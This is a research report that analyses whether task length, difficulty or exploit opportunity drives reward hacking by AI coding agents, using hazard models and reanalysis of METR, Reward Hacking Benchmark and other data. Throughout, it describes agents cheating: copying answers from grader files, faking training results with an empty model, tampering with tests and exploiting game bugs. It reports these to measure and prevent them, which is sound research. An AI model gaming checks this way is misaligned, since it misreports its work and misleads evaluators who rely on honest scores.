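# Separating task difficulty, task length and exploit opportunity in the cheating rates of AI agents

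## What counts as cheating, and why length, difficulty and opportunity rise together

AI coding agents are programs in which a language model writes code, runs commands and edits files to complete a task. Evaluators usually score the result automatically, most often with a suite of tests. An agent can pass by doing the work or by exploiting a weakness in the tests, the scoring code or the surrounding environment. Researchers call such exploitation cheating, reward hacking or specification gaming. Cheating appears to be more common on longer tasks, but these also tend to be harder and to offer more ways to cheat, so the trend alone does not show that length is the cause.

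The problem is already visible in early figures from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), which tests what AI models can do without supervision, ran OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on two collections of tasks, both described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). HCAST is a varied set of software tasks that take a skilled human between a minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench consists of seven difficult problems in machine-learning research, each rated at eight hours. o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, which works out at 30% of runs or somewhat more. It cheated in every run of one RE-Bench task.

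METR suggested several possible reasons for the 43-fold gap. On RE-Bench the model could see the entire scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have primed the model to think of bypassing it. The RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR used different scaffolding (the software that connects a model to its tools) for the two collections. One could add that every RE-Bench task is long, whereas some HCAST tasks take minutes, and that METR used different methods to detect cheating in each collection. Because all of these factors changed at once, nobody can tell from this one comparison how much of the gap comes from visible scoring, difficulty or anything else.

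### What cheating is

Thaman (2026) describes a harmless case in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. The agent received a 50-megabyte log from a computer service and had to list the IDs of records that matched a time window and certain error codes. Parsing and filtering the log takes about eight tool calls, where a tool call is one command the model issues, such as running a script or opening a file. In one run, o3 instead listed the contents of the task folder, found an index file meant for the grader, and copied the finished list from it in two calls. The list was correct and the grader marked it correct, but this was still cheating because whoever sets such a task plainly wants the agent to search the log.

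Cheating means getting credit for a task by exploiting the scoring, the tests or the environment against the task's evident intent. Evaluators word this differently. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) counts both exploiting bugs and using strategies that the task disallows. By that standard, the model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had run on its standard scaffold. The definition used by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) starts from out-of-scope actions, and AISI reports that every model it tested for cheating attempted it.

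The reference to intent separates cheating from misunderstanding. After o3 produced a plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Other cases are less clear. On one task, o3 often wrote code to read the answers to some programming-contest questions, wrongly assuming they were available to it. METR counted these runs as cheating but conceded that the label was debatable.

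The cheating rate also depends on whether failed attempts count. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,300 runs on very long software tasks and found that 13.8% contained at least one attempted exploit. No identified exploit earned any credit, so the rate is zero if only successes count.

An agent is a model together with its scaffold. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the first instruction to the final submission. It consists of steps, each normally one action and its result. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring procedure. The per-task cheating rate, such as the 0.7% on HCAST, is the share of runs that contain at least one act of cheating. The per-step hazard is instead the probability that an agent cheats at a given step if it has not cheated earlier in the run.

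### Length, difficulty and opportunity

Task length is how much work a task takes. Difficulty is how unlikely a given agent is to finish a task of a given length honestly. Exploit opportunity is how many exploits the environment contains and how easily the agent can find and use them. In principle, each can vary without the others. Renaming ten thousand files one by one is long but easy, while the same agent may fail at a one-page proof every time. The folder for either task could contain an answer key.

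Task length can be measured in several units, which need not agree. Desai and colleagues estimate that the tasks they assembled would take a human expert between 40 and 400 hours, while the agents had time limits of 2 to 10 hours. Counts of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) vary with the scaffold, and GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million per run in one scaffold and 4.8 million in another. Human time also depends on who does the task. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same issues. A run can also take many actions but make few changes to the outside world, which is the measure that matters. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run with 98 actions over 22 minutes that made only two such changes, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person.

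Units measured from the run itself, such as steps, tokens or hours of agent time, have a more serious defect for the study of cheating, because failure makes a run longer and cheating can make it shorter. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. In the log example, cheating cut eight calls to two, and Desai and colleagues report that attempted exploits used 0.05 to 0.45 times as many tokens as honest runs on the same task. Sorting runs by step count will therefore put some short but hard tasks among the long ones, and some long tasks that the agent cheated on among the short ones. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) avoids this by defining length as the minimum number of effective actions that an ideal agent would need. That number does not depend on any particular run, but somebody has to establish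 it for every task, for instance from an expert's demonstration.

Difficulty is relative to the agent, and human time is only a rough guide to it. Kwa and colleagues found that models succeed less often on tasks that take humans longer, but that tasks with the same human time vary widely in difficulty for models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to see how human time translates into difficulty for AI. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but climbs outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark in which agents operate ordinary computer programs, 76.3% of the tasks that take a skilled human over two hours were hard for agents, as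 were 44.4% of the tasks that take a human under half an hour.

Which tasks count as hard also changes as models improve. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, reports that models which solve more problems generally cheat less, but it does not rule out that the cheating has only shifted to harder tasks.

### Why they rise together

A long task has more parts to get wrong. If an agent gets each part right 95% of the time, and the parts are independent, it will complete a five-part task in 77% of runs and a twenty-part task in 36%. Benchmark builders strengthen this link between length and difficulty by selecting tasks for both. Desai and colleagues did so, and their collection includes writing a C compiler and porting Kubernetes, a large system for managing servers, to another programming language.

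Long tasks also involve more files, and over several hours an agent has time to inspect visible tests, build scripts and anything else the graders left within reach. Long projects need more elaborate scoring, and each additional check is another thing the agent can tamper with. Some of the exploits that Desai and colleagues recorded took 30 to 40 steps or more, so an agent on a ten-step task could not have completed them, even if it was inclined to cheat.

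Longer tasks can also leave more of the program untested. For *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) built 30 programming tasks with tests that the agent can see. The short tasks average 5,100 lines of code and 53 visible tests, and the long ones average 45,600 lines and 54 tests, so the number of visible tests per thousand lines falls from about ten to about one. The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of components, since ten components can interact in 45 pairs and a hundred in 4,950. An agent that passes every visible test on a large program may therefore have left most of these interactions unbuilt. Zhao and colleagues call code size a coarse proxy for length, since some small programs have intricate interactions and some large ones divide neatly into separate modules.

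Experimenters who try to change one factor tend to change another as well. Thaman made harder versions of his tasks and kept the available exploits the same, but the harder versions were also longer, with the median honest solution rising from 12 tool calls to 23. He also joined tasks into longer chains. The fifth link was the first whose result the agent could not check for itself, so a five-link chain differs from a four-link chain in more than length.

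### A worked example

Suppose that task length has no effect on cheating. Agents cheat in 1% of runs on easy tasks and 10% of runs on hard tasks, whether the tasks are short or long. Suppose also that 20% of short tasks and 80% of long tasks are hard. A thousand runs on short tasks and a thousand on long tasks would then give the following results.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
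| Short tasks | 8 of 800 runs (1%) | 20 of 200 runs (10%) | 28 of 1,000 (2.8%) |
| Long tasks | 2 of 200 runs (1%) | 80 of 800 runs (10%) | 82 of 1,000 (8.2%) |

In the last column, the cheating rate is nearly three times as high for long tasks, but in the other two columns length has no effect. Difficulty is a confounder here, a factor that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome and so produces a misleading association. Harder tasks take longer, and they also give the agent more to gain from a shortcut. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gives some direct support for the second point. It reports an experiment that raised the difficulty of three puzzle games, in Wordle by allowing fewer guesses, and cheating rose with difficulty for most models and games.

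The arithmetic would be identical if the columns were labelled "scoring code hidden" and "scoring code visible", which is why METR's two figures are so hard to interpret. But the size of the gap between them does limit the possible explanations. If o3 cheats on 1% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, its average rate on any mixture lies between 1% and 10%, so the raw rates can't differ by more than a factor of ten. For difficulty alone to explain a 43-fold gap, o3 would have to cheat at least 43 times as often on hard tasks as on easy ones. The same applies to visible scoring or any other single explanation, and a combination of several is easier to believe.

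Confounding can also hide a real effect. Suppose that length doubles the cheating rate, from 4% to 8% where the tests are open to tampering and from 1% to 2% where they are locked. If the designers guarded the long tasks more carefully, so that the tests are open in 80% of short tasks but only 30% of long ones, the raw rates are 3.4% for short tasks and 3.8% for long ones, and the doubling is almost invisible. This is a realistic worry because Desai and colleagues had adversarial agents search their long tasks for exploits and patched what they found before measuring anything.

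Comparing tasks that are equally difficult and equally open to exploits controls for a confounder, but it is not always appropriate. When a longer run leads the agent to open more files, and one of those files holds an answer key, length affects cheating partly through exploit opportunity. Opportunity is then a mediator, and holding it constant removes some of the effect the analyst wanted to measure. A related problem arises in studies of task success, where *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that comparing different tasks cannot separate changes in risk within a task from differences between tasks.

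The right remedy depends on why agents cheat. If the honest route is too hard for them, evaluators can set tasks within their reach or give credit for honestly reporting failure, and cheating on any given task should decline as models become more capable. If the cause is exposed tests and leftover answer files, evaluators can lock or remove them, and a better model might cheat more because it finds exploits that earlier models missed. If each additional step carries its own risk, neither measure is enough, and evaluators would also need shorter runs and regular inspection along the way. A week of routine work in a well-guarded environment would add little cheating if difficulty or opportunity is the cause, but if every step adds risk, the risk would grow throughout the week.

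## Per-task rates and per-step hazard rates

Two simple models of cheating make different predictions about long tasks. In one, each run is honest or dishonest from the start, so its length doesn't affect the chance of cheating. In the other, each step carries the same small risk of cheating, so the chance that the agent cheats at least once grows with the number of steps. Real agents probably match neither model exactly, but researchers can compare measured cheating rates with the predictions of both.

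### The two models and the general form

Let P be the per-task cheating rate and n the number of steps a task requires. In the per-task model, P does not depend on n, so an agent that cheats in 5% of ten-step runs would also cheat in 5% of thousand-step runs. This could happen if the agent commits to an approach in its first plan, or if some environments have an answer key in plain view and the others have none.

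In the constant-hazard model, the per-step hazard has the same value h at every step. The agent gets through one step honestly with probability 1 − h, and through n steps with probability (1 − h)^n, which gives

P = 1 − (1 − h)^n

With a hazard of 0.1% per step, P is 1% after 10 steps, 9.5% after 100 and 63% after 1,000. As long as P is small, it is roughly h times n, so doubling the length nearly doubles the rate. Later the growth slows because more of the runs have already cheated. A plot of cheating rates against length would therefore flatten as if the hazard had fallen, even though it is constant.

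A change of scale removes this distortion. Rearranging the formula gives −log(1 − P) = n × (−log(1 − h)). The left side is the cumulative hazard, the total risk that a run has faced, and it grows in exact proportion to n. Taking the logarithm once more turns the constant-hazard model into a straight line with slope 1 when plotted against log n. The per-task model becomes a flat line, with slope 0. Both are special cases of

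log(−log(1 − P)) = a + b log n + c × difficulty + d × opportunity

where a sets the overall level of cheating and b measures how strongly it depends on length. The table shows what different values of b imply for an agent that cheats in 5% of hundred-step runs, with difficulty and opportunity held constant.

| b | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% | Per-task model |
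| 0.5 | 1.6% | 5% | 15% | Falling hazard, or runs that differ in proneness |
| 1 | 0.5% | 5% | 40% | Constant hazard, so pure exposure |
| 1.5 | 0.2% | 5% | 80% | Rising hazard |

An evaluator who tests only hundred-step tasks cannot tell these cases apart, although they differ by a factor of 16 at a thousand steps.

One more unit of difficulty multiplies the cumulative hazard by e^c at every length, and d works the same way for opportunity. Difficulty can therefore be expressed in terms of length. If c is 0.7 and b is 0.5, one unit of difficulty doubles the cumulative hazard, and so does making the task four times as long. The equation assumes that these multipliers are the same for short and long tasks. If an exploit becomes reachable only after several hours of work, the analyst has to add a term that lets the effect of opportunity vary with length.

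With difficulty and opportunity constant, the equation describes a Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts:

P = 1 − exp(−(n/s)^b)

Here s is the scale, the length at which 63% of runs have cheated, and b is the shape. The hazard at step n is roughly proportional to n^(b − 1). With a shape of 0.5, the hazard at step 400 is half what it was at step 100, and with a shape of 1.5 it is double. At b = 0, all the cheating would have to happen at the very start, so the curve no longer describes a process in time.

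Logistic regression is more familiar and gives almost the same slope when cheating is rare, but the two methods give different results when cheating is common. If an agent cheats in half of its runs and the tasks become twice as long, a constant hazard per step raises the rate to 75%, whereas a logistic curve with a slope of 1 raises it to 67%. With either method, n has to be the length of the task, not the number of steps the agent took.

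### From half-lives to falling hazards

The hazard-rate approach comes from work on task failure. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used success rates published by Kwa and colleagues and proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute a human would need for the task. Under this model, success declines exponentially with task length, and every agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Ord's explanation was that long tasks consist of many subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the whole task.

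The model predicts that an agent reaches 80% success at 0.32 times the task length at which it reaches 50%. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% length was 15 minutes and the 50% length was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data, but called for a formal comparison with other curves. The model fit the human results less well. Humans succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, which implies a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but the measured rate was above 20%.

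In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. In February, Ord reported in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that Hamilton's shape values were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for humans. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* gives Hamilton's range for the leading models as 0.6 to 0.9. Ord accepted Hamilton's result and concluded that agents' hazards probably decline as a task goes on.

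The shape strongly affects predicted success on long tasks. On a task ten times as long as its half-life, an agent with a constant hazard would succeed 0.1% of the time. With a shape of 0.6 it would succeed 6% of the time, and with the human value of 0.37 about 20%. But Ord also noted that METR's own curve, the log-logistic, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and the two differ widely at the extremes. The task length at which agents succeed 99% of the time is a twentieth as long under the Weibull as under the log-logistic. A curve can fit the middle of the data and still be badly wrong for tasks much shorter or longer than those tested.

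### Heterogeneity and state dependence

A slope below 1 can occur even when the hazard stays constant within every run. Suppose that half of all environments are leaky, with a constant cheating hazard of 2% per step, and half are well guarded, with a constant hazard of 0.1%. At the first step, the average hazard is 1.05%. By step 100, the agent has cheated in 87% of the runs in leaky environments, so most of the runs that are still honest are in guarded ones. The average hazard across all the runs that are still honest is then 0.34%. An analyst who compared cheating rates at 10 and 100 steps would find a slope of about 0.8 and might wrongly conclude that agents become more honest as they work.

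Heterogeneity means that some runs or environments are more prone to cheating than others, and that this difference is fixed. The per-task model is the most extreme case, in which some runs are certain to cheat immediately and the rest never cheat.

State dependence is a real change in the hazard, caused by what has already happened in the run. An agent that has failed the same test ten times may open the test file to see how the scoring works, which would raise the hazard. One that has searched the folder and found nothing to exploit may have a lower hazard from then on. An evaluator can erase this history by restarting the agent halfway through a long run. That helps if repeated failures were making the agent more likely to cheat, but not if the cause is a leaky environment, because the restarted agent faces the same leak.

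In a footnote to his 2025 essay, Ord notes that tasks with different constant hazards would together look like tasks with a falling hazard. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* proves that, under its model of differences between tasks, the fitted Weibull shape is only a lower limit on the true shape, so a fitted shape below 1 is compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard within each task. In one simulation, where every task had a constant hazard but the tasks differed greatly, the fitted shape was 0.53, lower than the 0.6 that persuaded Ord.

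Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard is constant. Two runs of a task share whatever makes that task prone to failure, so the chance that both succeed equals the chance that a single run would survive twice the cumulative hazard. If the hazard is constant, doubling the length of a task doubles its cumulative hazard. The same test would work for cheating. Suppose that both runs are honest in 85% of pairs on 100-step tasks. If 85% of single runs on 200-step tasks are also honest, the hazard is constant. A rate of 88% on the longer tasks would suggest a falling hazard, and 80% a rising one.

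This method gives no clear sign of a falling hazard for any model in METR's data on failure. It points to a rising hazard for all five of the most capable models in METR's earlier data release, at least when the comparison uses runs launched at different times. The same holds for three of five in the later release. But when the analysis of that release is limited to tasks that humans completed while being timed, the result is inconclusive for all ten leading models. Ord's retraction therefore looks premature, because the data do not show a falling hazard, although they do not establish a constant one either.

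The method assumes that runs of the same task are independent given the task, and that long tasks contain the same mix of prone and guarded environments as short ones. It also detects only differences between tasks, not between runs of the same task. If the agent's first plan varies at random between runs and determines whether the agent will cheat, pairs of runs will look unrelated, and the analyst will mistake heterogeneity for a falling hazard.

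### What has to hold for cheating

All of these shape values describe failure, not cheating. Using the same equation for cheating requires a unit of length that tracks the chances to cheat. Human time is a reasonable proxy for the number of subtasks that could go wrong. But if the agent can cheat only at the final submission, a ten-hour task offers no more chances to cheat than a ten-minute one, and b will be close to 0. If every newly opened file might contain an answer, tool calls are a better unit than human hours.

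A second condition is that the first hour of an eight-hour task resembles a one-hour task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* calls this the prefix assumption and points out that it cannot be tested on METR's data, because no task appears at two lengths. The assumption is doubtful for cheating, because in one hour an agent on a short task may write the code, run the tests and submit, while an agent on a long task may still be reading documentation. A measured b above 1 could then mean only that agents reach the exploitable stage later on long tasks.

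Difficulty and opportunity must also be the same at every length, unless the analyst measures them and includes them in the equation. Evaluators must be equally likely to detect cheating in short and long runs.

An agent can fix a bug it introduced an hour earlier and complete the task, but an agent that deletes its exploit before submitting has still cheated under a definition that counts attempts. Ord suggested that humans may do better on long tasks because they are better at correcting their mistakes. Correcting mistakes is a plausible reason for the failure hazard to fall during a task, but it has no direct counterpart in cheating. Repeated setbacks can also lead an agent to look for a shortcut, so the failure and cheating hazards need not change in the same way over time, even within one run.

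### First cheats and repeated cheats

The rate P and the hazard h both concern the first cheat in a run. When logs record the step at which it happens, analysts can estimate the hazard directly instead of inferring it from tasks of different lengths. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for a different event, an agent's first claim of a reward within 20 steps. It treats each step up to and including the first claim as a separate observation, and uses logistic regression to estimate the probability of claiming at each step, given no earlier claim. Runs without a claim count as honest at all 20 steps and provide no information about what would have happened later. The same regression would work for cheating, with difficulty and opportunity among the predictors, although heterogeneity could still make the estimated hazard fall.

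If the hazard is 0.1% per step and stays the same after each cheat, the average number of cheats rises from one in a thousand-step run to ten in a ten-thousand-step run, while P, the probability of at least one cheat, rises only from 63% to nearly 100%. The average count is more useful for a long deployment in which every cheat does damage, but it depends on whether one cheat makes the next more likely.

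*BenchShield* (2026) describes a tool for finding exploitable flaws in agent benchmarks. Its annotators examined 456 runs and found 419 separate episodes of cheating in 314 of them (69%). Eighty runs had more than one episode. If every run had the same constant hazard and continued unchanged after a cheat, a 69% rate would imply about 530 episodes and about 150 runs with more than one. Differences in hazard between runs cannot explain the shortfall, because they would concentrate cheating in the prone runs and produce more repeats. A first cheat in these runs seems to have made another less likely, perhaps because it gave the agent what it needed or because the run ended soon afterwards. Some of the gap may also come from the counting, since the annotators treated a chain of linked exploits as one episode.

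### Runs that end before the agent cheats

So far we have assumed that the agent works until it cheats or runs out of steps. In practice, many runs end sooner because the agent finishes the task, submits a wrong answer or gives up, and it then has no further chance to cheat. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) models these alternatives as competing endings. Its event of interest is an action with effects outside the limits set by the operator, which is broader than cheating, but the same mathematics applies.

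At each step, let h be the probability that the agent cheats, f that it submits honest work, right or wrong, and g that it gives up. The chance that cheating occurs at a particular step is h times the chance that the run is still going. Adding this up over K steps, with constant hazards, gives

P = h / (h + f + g) × [1 − (1 − h − f − g)^K]

As K grows, P approaches h / (h + f + g), which is the share of endings that are cheats. This limit is 100% only if the agent never finishes and never gives up.

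Suppose the cheating hazard is 0.1% per step and the hazard of a run ending in any other way is 1% per step. With a limit of 100 steps, the agent cheats in 6.1% of runs. Raising the limit to 1,000 steps increases the rate only to 9.1%, because most runs end long before then. Comparing the two limits gives a log-log slope of about 0.2, even though the cheating hazard is constant and all runs are alike. A step limit is therefore a poor measure of exposure when agents rarely reach it.

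If a harder task lowers the hazard of the other endings from 1% to 0.1%, the cheating rate rises from 9% to 43% with the same limit of 1,000 steps, although the agent is no more inclined to cheat at any given step. Difficulty increases cheating here only by keeping the agent at work for longer. It therefore has a large effect on the cheating rate per task but none on the hazard of cheating per step.

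A common error is to code completed runs as censored, as if they had continued unobserved. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, the standard survival curve, then gives the cheating rate for an imaginary agent that never finishes. In the easier version of the task, this estimate would be 63% at 1,000 steps, when the true rate is 9.1%. Bouke recommends the Aalen–Johansen estimator, which counts each kind of ending separately.

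Giving up is the ending that evaluators can influence most directly. Bouke cites ImpossibleBench, a set of tasks whose tests contradict their instructions, so passing any of them requires cheating. When GPT-5 could flag a task for a human, its cheating rate on one part of the benchmark fell from 54% to 9%. If the cheating hazard per step did not change and the runs were long enough, an honest ending must have become about twelve times as likely at each step. But the new option may also have made the model less inclined to cheat, and Bouke points out that we cannot separate the two effects using the published rates.

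Bouke divides the hazard into the probability that the agent attempts a forbidden action and the probability that the environment lets the attempt succeed. In one study that Bouke cites, agents attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%. The first probability resembles the agent's propensity and the second exploit opportunity, but opportunity may also affect the first, because an agent may make more attempts where the environment offers more openings.

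Few evaluations publish enough data to estimate hazard rates. Bouke audited 102 evaluations of agent safety and found that only 26 release any step-by-step records. The published results of 79 do not distinguish running out of budget from failing. None reports everything needed to estimate all the competing hazards.

### Can exposure explain the gap between HCAST and RE-Bench?

METR's rates for o3, 0.7% on HCAST and about 30% on RE-Bench, allow a rough test of the constant-hazard model in human time. Each RE-Bench task counts as eight human-hours. If we assume that the HCAST runs average one human-hour, a hazard of 0.7% per hour gives 1 − 0.993^8, or about 5.5%, over eight hours. To reach 30%, the hazard on RE-Bench would have to be about six times higher, at 4.4% per hour. The per-task model fits worse, because it predicts 0.7% on both collections.

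The one-hour average is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. With an average of half an hour, exposure would predict 11% on RE-Bench, and with nine or ten minutes it would explain the whole gap. The relevant average is the arithmetic mean, in which one 30-hour task counts as much as 180 ten-minute ones. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates human completion times for many benchmarks, reports that METR based its HCAST times on 563 attempts by 140 skilled people. It gives no mean, but Kwa and colleagues provide a rough check for a subset of HCAST. They report 2,529 hours of human attempts, almost all of it on 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. Subtracting eight hours for each of the roughly 100 RE-Bench attempts leaves nearly four hours per HCAST attempt.

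That figure includes failed attempts, and people did not attempt the tasks in the same proportions as o3. But it makes a mean of ten minutes very unlikely and suggests that one hour may be too low. If the true mean were four hours, exposure would predict a rate of only 1.4% on RE-Bench, and the hazard there would have to be 25 times higher.

Length alone could still explain the difference between the two rates if the hazard rises during a task. With the one-hour average, b would have to be about 1.9, so the hazard would grow almost in proportion to the time already worked. The two rates don't rule this out, but the cheating was very uneven across the RE-Bench tasks. If METR ran the seven tasks equally often, the one on which o3 cheated every time accounts for 14 of the 30 percentage points, and the other six average about 18%. The hazard for those six would still be 3.6 times what HCAST implies,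 but the difference between tasks of equal length shows that something besides length has a strong effect.

A small independent experiment supports this. In *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*, a language model judge found cheating in all ten of o3's runs on a RE-Bench task about speeding up training. Clarifying the instructions made no difference, but a different added instruction reduced the count to three in ten, even though the task was just as long.

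In the general equation, the cumulative hazard on RE-Bench is about 51 times that on HCAST, and an eightfold increase in length accounts for a factor of 8^b. If b is 1, length contributes a factor of 8 and everything else a factor of 6.3. If b is 0.6, the value Ord reported for failure, length contributes 3.5 and everything else 15. If b is 0, everything else contributes the full 51. Two rates provide only one equation, so they cannot determine b or how much each of the other differences between the two collections contributes. *EvilGenie* reports that METR later found cheating in 18 of 789 GPT-5 runs, or 2.3%, but this figure pools both collections and so cannot be used to compare lengths.

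## Experiments that make the honest solution harder

Testing whether difficulty causes cheating requires making the honest solution harder while keeping task length and the available exploits the same. METR's comparison of HCAST with RE-Bench changed difficulty, length and exploits together. Later experiments isolate difficulty better, but most still lengthen the work or alter the exploits somewhat.

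### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

Thaman's benchmark has four families of tasks, each with six steps. In the data-pipeline family, the agent cleans event logs, extracts features and trains a small predictive model. In the other three, it traces a fault through service logs, speeds up a program, or rebuilds a dataset from fragments. The agent has a command line, Python, file access and 15 minutes per task, but no internet connection. Its instructions don't mention evaluation or monitoring.

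Thaman ran 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Software applies fixed rules to the log of each run and sorts any exploits into six categories:

- leakage, or taking answers from files that are not part of the task
- tampering with evaluation code or settings
- faking or skipping required steps
- exploiting weaknesses in how the grader reads the output
- tailoring the solution to known checks
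- disrupting the evaluation, for instance by crashing it

Faked or skipped steps were the most common exploits (31%), followed by leakage (24%). In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a model and report its performance. It read the program that checks submissions, saw that it never loads the trained model, and submitted an empty model file with invented figures. The submission passed the automated checks, and only a recomputation on hidden data exposed it.

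Thaman audited the rules by reading 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs. Three flagged runs were borderline because the agent had listed a folder containing answers but had not used them. He found no missed exploits among the unflagged runs, but 50 is a small sample for a benchmark on which several models cheat less than 1% of the time. If the rules missed an exploit in 2% of unflagged runs, a sample of 50 would include no missed exploits about 36% of the time.

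Each task has a standard and a hard version. The hard versions have two to ten times as much data, tighter time and memory limits, stricter output formats, more decoys and more hidden checks. All 13 models cheated more on the hard versions. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Thaman's explanation is that the later stages of a model's training suppress cheating only while honest solutions remain manageable, and that past this "complexity threshold" even well-behaved models become more likely to use exploits.

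Two levels of difficulty can't distinguish a threshold from a smooth increase in cheating. Differences between models are also larger than the effect of difficulty. DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training data but had different later training. On the standard tasks, V3 cheated in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%, a 23-fold difference. Moving from the standard to the hard versions multiplied V3's rate by 6.5 and R1-Zero's by 1.6.

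### Could the extra steps explain the rise?

The hard versions also raised the median honest solution from 12 tool calls to 23. Thaman treats this count as a measure of complexity, but it also measures length, so the rise in cheating might come only from extra exposure. Under the constant-hazard model, if exposure explains the whole increase, the hazard per call should be the same on both versions. This hazard is −ln(1 − P) divided by the number of calls, where P is again the cheating rate.

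Thaman published the first two columns of figures in the table, and the other three are this report's calculations from them. The last column shows what a model's cheating rate on hard versions would be if its standard hazard applied over 23 calls.

| Model | Standard | Hard | Hazard per call, standard | Hazard per call, hard | Hard rate if only exposure matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 1.25% | 1.10% | 24.9% |
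| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 1.05% | 0.95% | 21.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% | 0.73% | 0.72% | 15.5% |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.8% | 0.61% | 0.65% | 13.2% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | 0.59% | 0.58% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% | 0.39% | 0.44% | 8.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% | 0.33% | 0.37% | 7.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 0.08% | 0.18% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% | 0.07% | 0.16% | 1.5% |
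| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 0.05% | 0.17% | 1.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.6% | 3.4% | 0.05% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% | 0% | 0.08% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% | 0% | 0.05% | 0% |

Exposure alone is enough to explain the cheating rates of the seven models at the top. The predicted rates are within three percentage points of the measured ones, and the predictions for R1-Zero and o3 are too high. The six models at the bottom cheated more on the hard versions than exposure predicts, two to four times as much where the prediction isn't zero. Exposure would explain the rates of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 only if they had made about 56 and 79 calls, respectively, on the hard versions.

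Thaman supports the complexity threshold with a sign test showing that 13 increases out of 13 are very unlikely to be chance. But greater exposure would also raise the rate for every model that cheats at all, so the test does not favour difficulty over length. The low rates are also imprecise. Thaman's 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-V3's standard rate runs from 0.1% to 2.6%, and exposure alone would raise a true rate of 2.6% to 4.9% on the hard versions, more than the 3.9% he measured. The two models with no observed cheating could have a true standard rate of up to 1.3%, which exposure would raise to 2.5%.

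No single low-rate model therefore rules out exposure as the explanation, but the six together are stronger evidence against it. The published intervals imply about 275 results per model. If the hard versions had as many, the six models produced about 8 exploits on standard versions and 50 on hard ones, compared with about 15 expected on hard versions from exposure alone. If the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap this large roughly once in a thousand times. Something besides length therefore probably raised these models' cheating rates.

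Difficulty may not have caused the increase in cheating. Thaman states that the hard versions leave the available exploits unchanged, but they contain more decoys, and he lists decoys alongside cached answers as material that an agent should not be able to reach in a secure environment. Leakage was the main exploit for all four of the low-rate models that cheated on standard versions. If the decoys gave these models more forbidden files to open, opportunity rose too. Even a small rise in opportunity could explain the increases, which are only 1.2 to 3.3 percentage points across all six models.

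The call counts are also an imperfect measure of exposure, which depends on how many calls each model made in all its runs. The counts are medians, pooled across models, and cover only honest successes. If o3's average number of calls rose only from 12 to 18, exposure alone would produce a rate of 17.2% on the hard versions, and difficulty could explain the rest of the measured 19.6%. Tighter time limits also end some runs early, which reduces exposure. A cleaner experiment would use hard versions that take no more calls than the standard ones and record the honest success rate on both.

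### Games that get harder and shorter

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* comes close to that design in one of its puzzle games. Its software surrounds a text-based game with a simulated file system and plants exploits there. In the difficulty experiment, the agent could read a hidden file containing the solution or exploit a bug in the game's source code. In Wordle, a game of guessing a secret five-letter word, the buggy program fills out short guesses with letters from the secret word, so guessing a single letter exposes the other four. The software flags any use of either exploit automatically, without relying on a judge's opinion, but it also counts opening the solution file out of curiosity as cheating.

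Each game had five levels of difficulty.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle: guesses allowed | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Tower of Hanoi: disks | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
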